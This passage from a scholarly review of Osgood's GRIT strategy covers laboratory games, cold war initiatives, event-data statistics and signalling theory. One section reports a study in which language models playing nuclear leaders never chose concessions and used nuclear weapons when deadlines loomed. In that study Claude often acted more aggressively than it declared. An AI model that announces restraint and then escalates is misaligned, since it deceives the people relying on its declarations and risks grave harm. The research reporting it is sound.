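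In 1968, Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick tested Osgood's proposal with a disarmament game of this type. Some students faced a programmed opponent that matched their own level of disarmament, others faced one that went a little further than they had, and a third group played each other. Students cooperated more with either programmed opponent than with each other. This gave some support to both Osgood's proposal and tit-for-tat, the strategy the matching opponent played.

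Unlike real people, the programmed opponents could be relied on to do what they announced. Pilisuk and his colleagues found in 1967 that letting players communicate did not necessarily make them more cooperative, because they could use the messages to deceive. An announcement is useful to GRIT only if the announced step follows, and no government can guarantee that the way an experimenter can.

### Lindskold's simulated player

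Lindskold and his colleagues at Ohio University ran the main series of experiments on GRIT in the 1970s and 1980s. In one of the clearest, *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979), 96 people, half of them women, played against a simulated opponent. The opponents in the control and GRIT groups differed only in the middle of the game.

| Stage | Opponent in the control group | Opponent in the GRIT group |
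| --- | --- | --- |
| First block (10 trials) | Cooperates half the time | Cooperates half the time |
| Second block | Cooperates half the time | Announces a conciliatory strategy and carries it out, with some retaliation |
| Third block | Always cooperates | Always cooperates |

Lindskold also varied who chose first, since a government that takes an initiative has to act before it sees the other side's response. Some participants chose before the simulated player, some at the same time and some afterwards. Those who chose afterwards could exploit a cooperative move without having to predict it.

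People cooperated more with the GRIT player than with the control player in all three orders of choice. The difference lasted into the third block, when both groups faced the same opponent, which no longer retaliated. In the control group, however, people who chose second cooperated less than the others. Lindskold concluded that GRIT works even when the side using it is especially easy to exploit.

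In the third block, with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs given earlier, a participant who exploited the simulated player on ten trials would have scored 40 points, and one who cooperated throughout would have scored 30. The participants who kept cooperating therefore gave up points. Some may have done so out of caution, because they had seen retaliation in the second block and could not know that it had ended.

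The control condition makes GRIT look better than a stricter comparison might. The control opponent cooperated half the time whatever the other player did, so cooperating with it earned an average of 1.5 points, defecting earned 2.5, and cooperation brought no later benefit. In the second block, the GRIT player differed from this opponent in at least three ways: it announced a policy, cooperated more and responded to exploitation. The experiment shows that this combination works better than an unresponsive opponent, but not how much each part contributed.

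In other experiments, Lindskold's group compared GRIT with tit-for-tat and with competitive strategies. They also varied the relative power of the two sides and how hostile the simulated player had been beforehand. GRIT generally drew at least as much cooperation as the alternatives. Tit-for-tat is the harder comparison because it also rewards cooperation and punishes exploitation.

### Testing the rules one at a time

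The announcement is the easiest part of GRIT to isolate, because an experimenter can change the message and keep the moves the same. Lindskold and Finch did this in *Styles of Announcing Conciliation* (1981). Each of 48 people played 30 trials of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a simulated player. After the tenth trial, some received a handwritten note that said, in effect, "If you cooperate, I will". Others received a note in which the player promised to cooperate and explained that cooperating would get them both the most points. The rest received no note.

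Both notes increased cooperation, and the unconditional one increased it more, particularly in the last ten trials, when the simulated player always cooperated. This is the best laboratory evidence for Osgood's advice to invite an answer without demanding one. It isn't quite conclusive, because the unconditional note also gave a reason, which may explain part of its greater effect. Kennedy's conditional test halt of June 1963 fell somewhere between the two notes.

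The evidence on retaliation is weaker. In another experiment, participants penalised a programmed opponent, which retaliated with an equal penalty, a fixed penalty of five or twenty points, or no penalty. The opponent then sent a series of honest promises to cooperate. Participants who had received equal penalties responded more cooperatively at first than those who had received fixed penalties, which fits Osgood's view that a response should be proportionate to the offence. But the advantage faded, presumably because the opponent did nothing when participants exploited its promises. An opponent that had never retaliated was not significantly less persuasive than one that had retaliated equally. The experiment therefore gives some reason to avoid disproportionate retaliation, but little evidence that a government must retaliate before others will believe its promises.

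Osgood's insistence on keeping a deterrent is partly a claim about power. Lawler's *Power Processes in Bargaining* (1992) reviewed research on explicit bargaining, in which both sides accept that they are negotiating and exchange offers. The Prisoner's Dilemma is closer to tacit bargaining, in which each side tries to influence the other through its moves. Lawler defined power as the loss one side could impose on the other, and treated the two sides' total power as variable, so both can become more powerful at once. He argued that bargainers use more conciliatory and fewer hostile tactics when total power is high, and do the reverse when power is unequal. He found support for both claims in research on dependence and on mutual deterrence.

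If the same is true of governments, Osgood was right to protect the deterrent, and a large one-sided cut could backfire by making power unequal. Lawler's other proposition fits Osgood's proposal less well, because even perfectly matched disarmament reduces the harm each side can do to the other, which might weaken one of the reasons for being conciliatory.

Lawler's bargainers were already negotiating, whereas Osgood hoped that initiatives would help bring rivals into negotiations. Researchers had paid little attention to what makes parties start negotiating, so Barkat (2018), in *Reaching for ripeness*, designed an experiment on unilateral conciliatory steps and people's willingness to negotiate. Most earlier experiments counted cooperative choices in a game, which measures reciprocation but not the negotiations that were supposed to follow.

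In his 1978 restatement of GRIT, Lindskold also reviewed the laboratory evidence for each rule and judged it broadly favourable. Much of that research was about promises, threats or trust in general and was not designed to test GRIT. It makes the rules psychologically plausible, but to show that a rule matters to the strategy, an experimenter has to remove it and see whether the rest works less well, as Lindskold and Finch did with the announcement.

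By that standard, several rules have little or no separate support. Lindskold's 1979 experiment tested the simulated player's persistence as part of the package. A two-choice game does not allow larger steps or different kinds of steps, such as a scientific visit followed by a test halt. It also can't test the rule about verification, because every player sees every move. The rule about enlarging the steps, which the Americans did not follow in 1963, is therefore among the least tested in the laboratory.

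### From students to governments

The experiments refute the common objection that conciliation can only invite exploitation. Many people cooperated with a conciliatory player although they could have taken more points by exploiting it. This result is stronger than it would have been in an assurance game, because they were playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, which is less favourable to GRIT.

It is harder to say whether governments would do the same. A participant who trusts the wrong opponent loses only a few points. Someone may be generous when so little is at stake, or try to seem generous to the experimenter, and still refuse to take any risk with a nuclear force. Small stakes could also make the effect smaller in the laboratory, because players have less reason to fear mutual defection than Kennedy and Khrushchev had after Cuba. The size of the effect in the laboratory is therefore a bad guide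 to its size between states, and it isn't clear whether it is too large or too small.

The fixed payoffs are a more serious problem. Lindskold and Finch's unconditional note said that both players would get the most points by cooperating, and a participant could check this against the rules of the game because the experimenter had set the payoffs in advance. A government that makes the same claim about a test ban is asking its rival to accept a judgement that its own officials may dispute, as American officials did from 1958 to 1963.

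A participant also decides alone, while a government that wants to reciprocate has to persuade its military, legislature and allies. Horowitz objected that whole sectors of society made their living from the cold war, and a game between two students includes no such groups.

Programmed opponents let researchers attribute a change in behaviour to the strategy, but they leave only one side making real decisions. The simulated player stayed conciliatory because Lindskold had written its moves, so the experiments can't show whether a real initiator would do the same when its rival exploits it. They also can't show what happens if the initiator loses interest once the rival responds, as the Americans did in the autumn of 1963.

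In a 1967 experiment on ways of inducing cooperation, researchers had to exclude many people who cooperated so readily that they never encountered the strategy assigned to them. A strategy for dealing with hostility can be studied only on people who are hostile at some point. Excluding the others is reasonable, since GRIT is meant for hostile rivals, but the results then describe a selected group.

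### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used large language models, the AI systems behind modern chatbots, instead of human players. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

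On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, declared its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the declared one. The models chose from 30 options, which they saw as descriptions without numbers. Twenty-one applied pressure, from a diplomatic protest to an all-out nuclear attack. One returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. The other eight were conciliatory, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender.

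No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, not even a symbolic one, including when it was losing. The models sometimes reduced the pressure, but the most accommodating option they chose was a return to the original positions, which they selected 45 times, or in 6.9 per cent of cases. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier for the models to learn than giving in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

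The rules of the game suggest a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices. A side won by gaining enough territory or by being ahead on territory when time ran out. A side that took a conciliatory step therefore lost territory unless its rival took one at least as large. If both sides made equal concessions, neither gained territory, but both avoided the losses of troops and weapons that fighting would have caused.

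Payne compares the simultaneous choices to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but the scoring left out the shared benefit of mutual restraint, which matters most for GRIT. One side's territorial gain was always the other's loss, and GRIT is of little use to any two players in that position.

The instructions also discouraged restraint. In one scenario, the models read that "backing down will be interpreted as strategic weakness" and would cost them allies. In another, they read that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. Osgood had hoped to change how leaders interpret a conciliatory step, but in these scenarios the models were told in advance how everyone would interpret one.

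The models also could not announce an initiative early enough for the rival to prepare a response. According to Payne's description of the procedure, each side saw the other's declaration only on the following turn, together with the action already taken. A model could still build a reputation for honesty. Lindskold's experiments had measured how people respond to announced conciliation, whereas Payne's experiment shows only whether models would begin conciliation unprompted, under rules that penalised them for it.

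In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and acted with restraint, and it lost all four of these games against the other models, which learned that they could safely escalate. These losses don't show that GRIT fails, because GPT-5.2 wasn't following it. Osgood wanted a government to answer exploitation promptly and in proportion, whereas GPT-5.2 issued 241 conditional threats over the tournament, against Claude's 34, and often failed to act on them. Restraint lasted when GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself. That game ran for the full 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

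GPT-5.2's restraint didn't last when time was short. It won six of its eight games with a deadline and used nuclear weapons in all of them. That is roughly what one would expect if its restraint depended on there being another turn. However, Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he can't completely separate the two effects.

The second pattern is that Claude behaved like the patient exploiter that worried Osgood's critics. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its declarations 84 per cent of the time, but at middle levels, 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had declared. In one game, Claude began by returning its forces to their original positions, and Gemini responded by de-escalating. Claude then gradually increased the pressure and won. Under GRIT, Claude would have answered Gemini's de-escalation with a larger conciliatory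 step.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that the scenarios are a small sample of possible crises. He expected newer models to replace the three he tested soon, and they have. No human players faced the same scenarios, so the experiment can't show whether people would have used the eight conciliatory options. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated American-Chinese crisis. But he also reports that OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative in his earlier Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, which covered nearly 32,000 decisions, even when cooperation badly hurt their results. The models' readiness to cooperate evidently depends a good deal on the game. A fairer test of GRIT would use a game in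 which both sides gain from restraint and can announce a step before taking it.

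## Later superpower initiatives and statistical tests

In other cold war cases, one superpower also moved first, and in some of them its rival did nothing. In *Arms Control without Treaties* (1998), George Bunn, a former arms control negotiator, and the historian David Holloway compared nine cases from 1953 to 1992. They contrasted GRIT with what they call conditional reciprocity, in which a government acts only if its rival takes a particular step in return. They found that most of the successful initiatives were conditional.

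The success of conditional offers seems to contradict Lindskold and Finch, whose players responded better to an unconditional promise. But Bunn and Holloway believe that secret talks came before every successful conditional exchange of the 1960s. A leader who has privately learned that the rival will accept a condition can safely attach it. Conditional offers may therefore have succeeded partly because leaders made them when they already expected the rival to accept.

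### Austria and the Soviet troop cuts

When Stalin died in March 1953, Soviet, American, British and French troops still occupied Austria. The next month, Eisenhower asked the new Soviet leaders for deeds and gave an Austrian treaty as an example. The Soviets insisted on a German settlement first until early 1955. The four powers signed the Austrian State Treaty on 15 May, ending what Ferring, in *The Austrian State Treaty of 1955 and the Cold War*, counts as seventeen years of occupation since the German invasion of 1938. In July the four powers' leaders met in Geneva for the first East-West summit since the war. The occupying troops left that autumn, and people in Austria could see that they had gone.

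The political scientist Deborah Welch Larson used Osgood's theory to study the case in *Crisis prevention and the Austrian State Treaty* (Larson, 1987). Drawing on her work, Bunn and Holloway write that Stalin's successors followed a GRIT-like strategy, which reduced American distrust enough to make the treaty and the summit possible. The treaty was a convincing step because the Soviet army gave up territory it already held. But Eisenhower had named the treaty as a test of Soviet intentions, and Osgood wanted the side taking the initiative to choose its own steps.

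A change of leadership is an obvious alternative explanation. Stalin's death can't fully explain the treaty, which came 26 months later, but Khrushchev was gaining the upper hand over his rival Georgy Malenkov just as Soviet policy on Austria changed. The Soviets also got something in return. The article *Hidden Hands and Cross-Purposes* (2012) describes a political quid pro quo behind the treaty, and Austria declared itself permanently neutral that October. Mueller's *A Good Example of Peaceful Coexistence* shows that the Kremlin then used Austria to show other Western countries what neutrality could bring them. Knight, who studied British policy in occupied Austria, adds that the American commitment had become less important to the Austrians.

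So the treaty looks more like a bargain than a gesture. The summit is better evidence for GRIT, because the Soviets had not obtained it as part of the Austrian deal, but the effect was limited. Eisenhower proposed in Geneva that each side let the other fly over its territory to look for preparations for war, and McDonnell records that the Soviets rejected the plan within two weeks.

Khrushchev's troop cuts drew a much weaker response. Between 1953 and 1961 he removed more than two million men from the Soviet armed forces, and he closed bases in Finland and China. The Eisenhower administration called the cuts propaganda, said the Soviet economy had forced them and that they had little military importance in the nuclear age, and made no cuts in return. Khrushchev did need workers for farms and factories, and he undermined the gesture by boasting about his missiles and threatening West Berlin.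 In 1961 Kennedy asked for more missiles and called up reserves over Berlin, and Khrushchev abandoned the latest round of cuts. His successors enlarged the army again.

### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate. He limited biological research to defensive work such as immunization and asked the Defense Department how to dispose of existing stocks. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969), he did not make any of these steps depend on the Soviet Union. He also backed a British draft treaty banning biological warfare, which only Canada had supported until then, and hoped other nations would follow. He promised only that the United States would not use chemical weapons first.

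The announcement gave no figures for the American stocks. The United States had destroyed them by 1973, although a Senate committee later learned that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small quantity of toxin. In his written *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, Nixon dealt only briefly with the risk that an enemy would not show the same restraint. He said the policy would not leave the United States open to surprise, and that American intelligence would keep watching other countries' biological programmes.

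At first the initiative seemed to have worked. According to the State Department document collection *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the Soviets already had a proposal before the United Nations to ban chemical and biological weapons, and their foreign minister had discussed it with the American secretary of state earlier that autumn. In 1971 the Soviets agreed to deal with biological weapons separately. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making or stockpiling them, opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. According to the State Department's official history, Nixon's announcement was meant to prepare the way for such a treaty.

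The Soviet government signed the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but did not learn how large the programme was until after a senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

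The convention had no inspectors, and a plant making germs for weapons can look much like one making vaccines. Nixon had therefore broken Osgood's rule that steps should be easy to verify, at least for the Soviet response. He had followed the rule about keeping a deterrent, because the United States still had its nuclear weapons, so the Soviet cheating did not leave it defenceless. Anyone assessing Nixon's initiative in 1975 would probably have called it a success, but the case shows that a signed treaty doesn't prove that a rival has reciprocated.

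### Gorbachev's test halt

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. On 29 July he announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August. In March 1986 he said the halt would last until the next American test, but after the Americans tested he extended it anyway, in May and again in August. Seismographs could detect all but the smallest explosions, and Gorbachev said in February 1986 that he was ready to accept on-site inspection, the issue that had blocked a full test ban in 1963.

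The Reagan administration never matched the Soviet halt in nuclear testing, and the Soviet Union tested again in February 1987, after more than eighteen months. Writers disagree about whether the halt was an example of GRIT. Some count it as a unilateral initiative, while the political scientist Alexander George thought it too conditional. Gorbachev's decision to continue the halt after the American tests supports the first view, although it also meant that the United States could ignore his conditions without consequence.

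A parallel halt in testing anti-satellite weapons had a different result. The Soviet leader Yuri Andropov promised in 1983 not to be the first to put such weapons in space. Gorbachev later kept up the halt and asked the Americans to join it. The administration refused and conducted a test in 1985, but in 1986 Congress cut off money for tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviets also refrained. Congress kept some version of this restriction until 1995.

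Congress also responded to a later Soviet halt in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in 1990, and in October 1991 Gorbachev formally declared another one-year moratorium. A year later Congress restricted American tests and set a date for ending them. President Bill Clinton then continued the pause, and Britain, which used the American test site, stopped too. China and France kept testing until 1996, when all five countries signed a comprehensive test ban treaty, which has still not come into force.

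Gorbachev made much the same offer in 1985 and 1991. In 1985, the United States still saw the Soviet Union as its main enemy and wanted to test new weapons. By the time of the 1991 offer, the Cold War was over and many in Congress saw less need for new warheads. These changes explain the different American responses more than anything in the offer itself.

### The troop cuts of December 1988

Gorbachev announced a much larger step at the United Nations on 7 December 1988. The Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men within two years. By 1991 it would withdraw and disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and reduce its forces there by 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks. He did not make the cuts conditional, but clearly hoped other countries would follow. The withdrawals went further than any proposal NATO had made in 14 years of talks on conventional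 forces. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that if the Soviets carried them out, the threat of a surprise attack on Western Europe would practically disappear.

Gorbachev followed the speech with more steps, as Osgood would have advised. His Warsaw Pact allies announced their own cuts, and the Pact published the detailed figures on its forces that NATO had sought for years. He also agreed in principle that the Pact would give up its large lead in tanks and artillery. NATO had not promised anything in return for these measures.

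The West reciprocated, but with smaller steps. In May 1989 NATO agreed to discuss limits on combat aircraft and helicopters, which it had previously refused to do. It also gave up a planned replacement for its short-range Lance nuclear missile. In July 1990 it declared that it would use nuclear weapons only as a last resort and offered to remove nuclear artillery shells from Germany once talks on short-range weapons began. Soviet commanders complained that NATO refused to consider cuts in naval forces, where it was furthest ahead. Bunn and Holloway think Gorbachev might have been better protected from this criticism if he had consulted the Americans beforehand, though Washington was then between administrations.

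The cuts had no inspection arrangements at first. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which both alliances signed in November 1990, supplied definitions, limits and inspections. By then the communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen, and Soviet troops were leaving altogether. Bunn and Holloway credit Gorbachev's policies with starting the events that ended the cold war. They also report that Soviet conservatives thought he had given away too much, and that many supported the attempted coup against him in August 1991.

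### September and October 1991

After the coup failed, Soviet republics began to break away, and some of the smaller Soviet nuclear weapons were on their territory. President George H. W. Bush worried that Moscow would lose control of these weapons. On 27 September 1991 he announced what became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. The United States would bring home all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads from abroad and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships. It would keep only a few hundred aircraft bombs in Western Europe. It would dismantle more than 3,000 warheads and store more than 1,000. Bush also took bombers and some long-range missiles off alert and cancelled several missile programmes. He invited the Soviets to respond but did not wait for them to do so.

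Gorbachev responded eight days later and went further. He promised to withdraw all tactical nuclear weapons from Soviet ships and distant bases and to dismantle many of them. Bunn and Holloway expected the withdrawal to involve more than 10,000 weapons. Gorbachev also took about 500 long-range missiles and the Soviet bomber force off alert, and accepted Bush's offer of talks on long-range missiles with several warheads. Matthew Bunn calls the resulting cuts the fastest nuclear reductions ever. Bidgood also regards Bush's policy as GRIT.

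The two leaders could act quickly because neither needed a treaty or a legislature's approval, but this also made the cuts harder to verify. The two countries were dismantling between 1,500 and 2,000 warheads a year in the late 1990s, according to the reports Bunn and Holloway cite, but they still had no comprehensive agreement on counting them. The United States paid for a Russian building to store the dismantled parts. The talks on long-range missiles produced the START II treaty, which never came into force.

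Self-interest explains a good deal of this exchange. The Soviets had already started bringing weapons back from the republics before Bush spoke, and nuclear artillery in Germany had little use after the Warsaw Pact dissolved. Both governments would probably have withdrawn many of the weapons without a response from the other. The 1991 exchange was therefore an easier test of GRIT than a Prisoner's Dilemma or an assurance game would be. Bush's announcement may have made the Soviet withdrawal faster and broader, and easier for Gorbachev to defend to his commanders.

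### Gorbachev's motives

In the subtitle of the RAND paper *Gorbachev and GRIT*, Bitzinger asks whether arms control succeeded "because of unilateral actions or in spite of them". This is hard to answer because a leader who makes conciliatory gestures usually also has different goals than his predecessors. In *Gorbachev's Arms Control Strategy*, Nogee argues that Gorbachev considered an arms control agreement essential to his domestic reforms and was willing to make real concessions to get one. If so, he might have reached the same agreements through ordinary bargaining.

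In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. This was ten months after the end of the Soviet halt to nuclear testing, which the United States had not matched, and a year before Gorbachev announced unilateral troop cuts. He obtained the treaty largely by moving towards American positions in negotiations, including the "zero option" that Reagan had proposed. Unilateral restraint may have improved his image in the West, but these concessions explain the treaty more directly.

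Gorbachev's domestic needs could explain why he reduced his forces, but not why he announced the cuts at the United Nations or why NATO then discussed weapons it had previously kept out of the talks. *Gorbachev's arms control moves*, an article written while the test halt was still in force, noted that an earlier Soviet government would probably have responded to the American tests with its own. Snyder (1988) found that Gorbachev's security ideas served his domestic programme, but also that he and his aides thought Soviet restraint and concessions could defuse American hostility, which is close to Osgood's theory. One of Gorbachev's advisers put this idea more provocatively when he told Western journalists that the Soviet Union would rob them of their enemy.

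It is unclear whether anyone in Moscow had learned this from Osgood. Bidgood points out that Kennedy's papers list a copy of Osgood's book sent to him by a man in Ann Arbor, but even that doesn't show that Kennedy opened it. Where the idea came from matters less to the larger question than whether fear was driving the rivalry. *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War* (1998) considers the possibility that the cold war was a conflict spiral. If it was, Gorbachev's reassurance could have removed part of the cause.

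A third explanation is that American pressure forced the Soviets to cooperate more. The historian John Lewis Gaddis and the political scientist Condoleezza Rice argued that Reagan's military build-up or firm bargaining had left Gorbachev with few attractive options. All three explanations can fit the events of those few years, so some researchers turned to the much longer record of everyday diplomacy.

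### Scoring forty years of diplomacy

In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Goldstein and Freeman used event data to study relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China as a long series of actions. Researchers produce event data by reading news reports and placing each reported action on a scale. One such collection, the Conflict and Peace Data Bank, has fifteen weighted categories, from voluntary union between two nations to full-scale war. A government's net cooperation towards another is the weighted total of its friendly acts in a period minus the weighted total of its hostile ones. If a government signs an agreement worth 30 points and makes two protests worth 6 each in the same month, its net cooperation is 18.

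Goldstein and Freeman then used a technique called vector autoregression. Three countries acting towards one another produce six series of scores, and the model estimates how each depends on past values of all six. A simplified version for two countries, with only one earlier month, looks like this:

American cooperation this month = *a* + *b* × American cooperation last month + *c* × Soviet cooperation last month + error

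A large *b* means that American policy tends to continue regardless of what the Soviets do. A positive *c* means that American cooperation tends to follow Soviet cooperation, as one would expect if the Americans reciprocate. The error term covers everything else, from elections to wars elsewhere. The researchers can then add a hypothetical initiative to the estimated equations and calculate the rival's predicted response.

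The table shows the extra cooperation the model predicts after three different Soviet policies if *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.2, ignoring the constant and errors. These numbers are invented.

| Soviet cooperation in months 0 to 3 | American answer in month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step of 10, then nothing | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A step of 10 every month | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
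| Steps of 10, 15, 20 and 25 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Goldstein and Freeman found that the superpowers reciprocated, but that their policies also had a lot of inertia. In their simulations, sustained initiatives did better than single ones, and a version of GRIT with steadily growing steps did best, ahead of tit-for-tat. They also described the effects of six actual initiatives, including the 1985 test halt, and called Soviet policy in the mid-1980s a "super-version" of GRIT.

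The ranking is unsurprising, because in a linear model like this one, more cooperation always produces a larger response if *c* is positive. In the invented example, every 10 points of Soviet initiative eventually bring 4 points of extra American cooperation, however many steps the Soviets have already taken. Osgood's congruity model implied instead that early steps change the rival's image of the initiator and so make later steps more persuasive. The simulations show why persistence helps against an inert bureaucracy, but they can't show whether GRIT changes how a rival interprets what it sees.

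The finding that the superpowers reciprocated has held up better. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* applied the same technique to 12 pairs of governments and found reciprocity in nearly all those with sustained conflict. *Detecting reciprocity at a global scale* (Frank, Obradovich and colleagues, 2018) used a different method and found reciprocity between many pairs of countries. But hostile acts can be reciprocal too, so two governments that trade insults every month could score highly for reciprocity.

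### What the scores leave out

Coders can score only what public sources report. The secret bargain over the Jupiter missiles would not have appeared in those sources when the two sides made it, and restraint often produces no event to report. During the Soviet test halt, newspapers covered the announcement and its extensions, but not each day that passed without a test. The data therefore probably understate the kind of behaviour GRIT is supposed to encourage.

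Adding up the scores also hides information. A month with a major concession and a major threat can look like a quiet one. A summit or treaty raises both governments' scores at once, so they appear to be answering each other even though they acted together. The scores don't record whether a government invited a response, although Osgood considered the invitation important.

Different data sets also disagree. Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff (1993), in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, compared two that covered 1979 to mid-1989. The correlation between their monthly scores was 0.52 for Soviet cooperation and 0.61 for American cooperation, so one data set accounts for only about 27 per cent of the variation in the other's Soviet scores and 37 per cent of the variation in its American scores.

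Schneider and colleagues nevertheless used such data to test the three explanations for the end of the cold war. They extended the Conflict and Peace Data Bank to 1989 and studied all 504 months from 1948. Gorbachev's rise to power had a clear effect: from March 1985, Soviet net cooperation towards the United States was about 35 points a month higher than the model otherwise predicted, which moved its baseline from −18 to about +17. The effect was nearly as large when they dated it from December 1984, by which time he was already running Soviet leadership meetings for the ailing Konstantin Chernenko.

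They then marked the months of 21 Soviet proposals, from the first missile moratorium of April 1985 to a promise in April 1989 to stop making weapons-grade uranium. The proposals had no significant additional effect, which at first sight suggests that Gorbachev rather than GRIT made the difference.

The test is too narrow to support that conclusion. It measured Soviet cooperation, whereas GRIT predicts a change in American cooperation. It also counted each proposal only in the month Gorbachev's government made it, so it would have missed a gradual change in trust. And it gave a repeated offer of a test ban the same weight as the removal of half a million soldiers. Schneider and colleagues show that Soviet behaviour changed abruptly when Gorbachev took power, but not how much his initiatives changed American behaviour.

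The evidence that American pressure worked is also mixed. They found no significant change in American behaviour when Reagan took office, since the deterioration had begun under President Jimmy Carter. The link between American and Soviet behaviour was strong during Reagan's presidency, the only period in which they reported an effect of American actions from the month before. That could mean Moscow was paying closer attention to Washington, but it doesn't show whether firmness or conciliation made the difference.

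### Answered and unanswered steps

The cases differ most clearly in whether the rival had its own reasons to make a matching step.

| Initiative | Rival's own reason to match it | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet troop cuts, 1953–1961 | Weak | None |
| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Weak | A treaty that the Soviets secretly broke |
| Soviet nuclear test halt, 1985–1987 | Weak, because Washington wanted to test | None |
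| Soviet troop cuts, 1988 | Moderate | Smaller Western steps |
| American withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Strong | Larger Soviet withdrawals within eight days |
| Soviet nuclear test halt, 1991 | Strong in Congress | American halt from 1992 |

Khrushchev cut about four times as many soldiers as Gorbachev promised to, but received less in return. He threatened the West while making the cuts, and American officials thought nuclear missiles had made those soldiers unimportant. Gorbachev removed tanks from the places where NATO feared an attack, published figures on his remaining forces, and made further concessions.

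Contact between the two governments also helped. In the 1950s, when Khrushchev's cuts went unanswered, American leaders repeatedly refused regular secret talks. By 1991 the two sides had been discussing arms control for years, and Bunn and Holloway find it hard to believe that Bush announced his withdrawals without consulting Moscow. But contact did not always lead to reciprocation. Reagan and Gorbachev met twice during the Soviet test halt, which Reagan declined to join.

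Some offers failed because the rival had nothing similar to give up. In the late 1970s Carter wanted a Soviet concession in return for cancelling the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill with radiation while causing less blast damage. The Soviets, who had no neutron bomb, proposed that both sides renounce it, which Carter's government considered inadequate. Osgood had let the rival choose how to reciprocate to avoid this problem, but the rival still has to choose something the first government values.

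McDonnell's study of nuclear cooperation offers a more general explanation. He finds that cooperation is more likely to last when neither side expects the other to gain an advantage from it, when leaders think about the long term, and when cheating is hard to hide. The last condition is not always necessary. Neither Nixon nor Bush had inspectors to check the Soviet response, but in 1991 the Soviet government had little reason to cheat because it wanted its scattered nuclear weapons back under central control. In the 1970s, by contrast, it wanted biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave it a chance to build them while the United States did not.

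## When a conciliatory step is believed: signalling theory

American officials dismissed Khrushchev's troop cuts of the 1950s as propaganda, but took Gorbachev's smaller cuts of 1988 seriously at once. Osgood's psychology doesn't fully explain the difference, since both leaders announced their cuts and carried them out. Game theorists ask how much each step would have set back a government that was planning an attack. They call a step a costly signal if a hostile side would lose too much by taking it, so that taking it reveals a side's intentions. This idea let them work out how large a step has to be to be believed, which Osgood and his early critics had argued about without settling.

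### The size of an informative step

Suppose government A wants government B's trust, but B doesn't know whether A would honour that trust or exploit it. A can take a conciliatory step of any size *x*, such as scrapping *x* squadrons of bombers. If A is trustworthy, the step lowers its payoff by 2*x*, because it loses some protection. If A is untrustworthy, the step lowers its payoff by 4*x*, because it also loses bombers it meant to use. B's trust is worth 6 to A if A is trustworthy and 8 if it isn't.

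A trustworthy A gains from the step if 2*x* is less than 6, so it will take a step of up to 3. An untrustworthy A gains only if 4*x* is less than 8, so it will go no further than 2. B can therefore tell which kind of government it is facing only if the step is between 2 and 3.

| Size of step | Net gain to a trustworthy A | Net gain to an untrustworthy A | What B can infer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
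| 1 | 4 | 4 | Nothing, because both would take it |
| 2.5 | 1 | −2 | A is trustworthy |
| 4 | −2 | −8 | Nothing, because neither would take it |

If B thought there was a 30 per cent chance that A was trustworthy, a step of 1 should leave that estimate unchanged, while a step of 2.5 should make B certain that A is trustworthy. A trustworthy A would choose a step just above 2, since a larger step would gain it nothing more. It would still give up about 4 to gain trust worth 6, and it has to do so only because B can't see its intentions.

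In this example, the untrustworthy government wants trust more than the trustworthy one does, so eagerness for good relations is not evidence of good faith. How large a step A will take depends on the value it places on trust divided by its loss from each unit of the step. This ratio is 3 for a trustworthy A and 2 for an untrustworthy one. If an untrustworthy A valued B's trust at 12 instead of 8, it would match any step a trustworthy A would take, and no step would convince B.

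This conflicts with Osgood's rule that early steps be safe. A step of 1 is safer than a step of 2.5, but it is worthless as evidence. The conflict is less severe if "safe" means that A keeps its deterrent, because a government with far more bombers than it needs can scrap enough of them for the loss to matter and still deter an attack. In his first articles, Osgood asked for steps that weakened a country somewhat without crippling it. That advice fits the example better than his 1980 criteria, which stressed limiting the risk.

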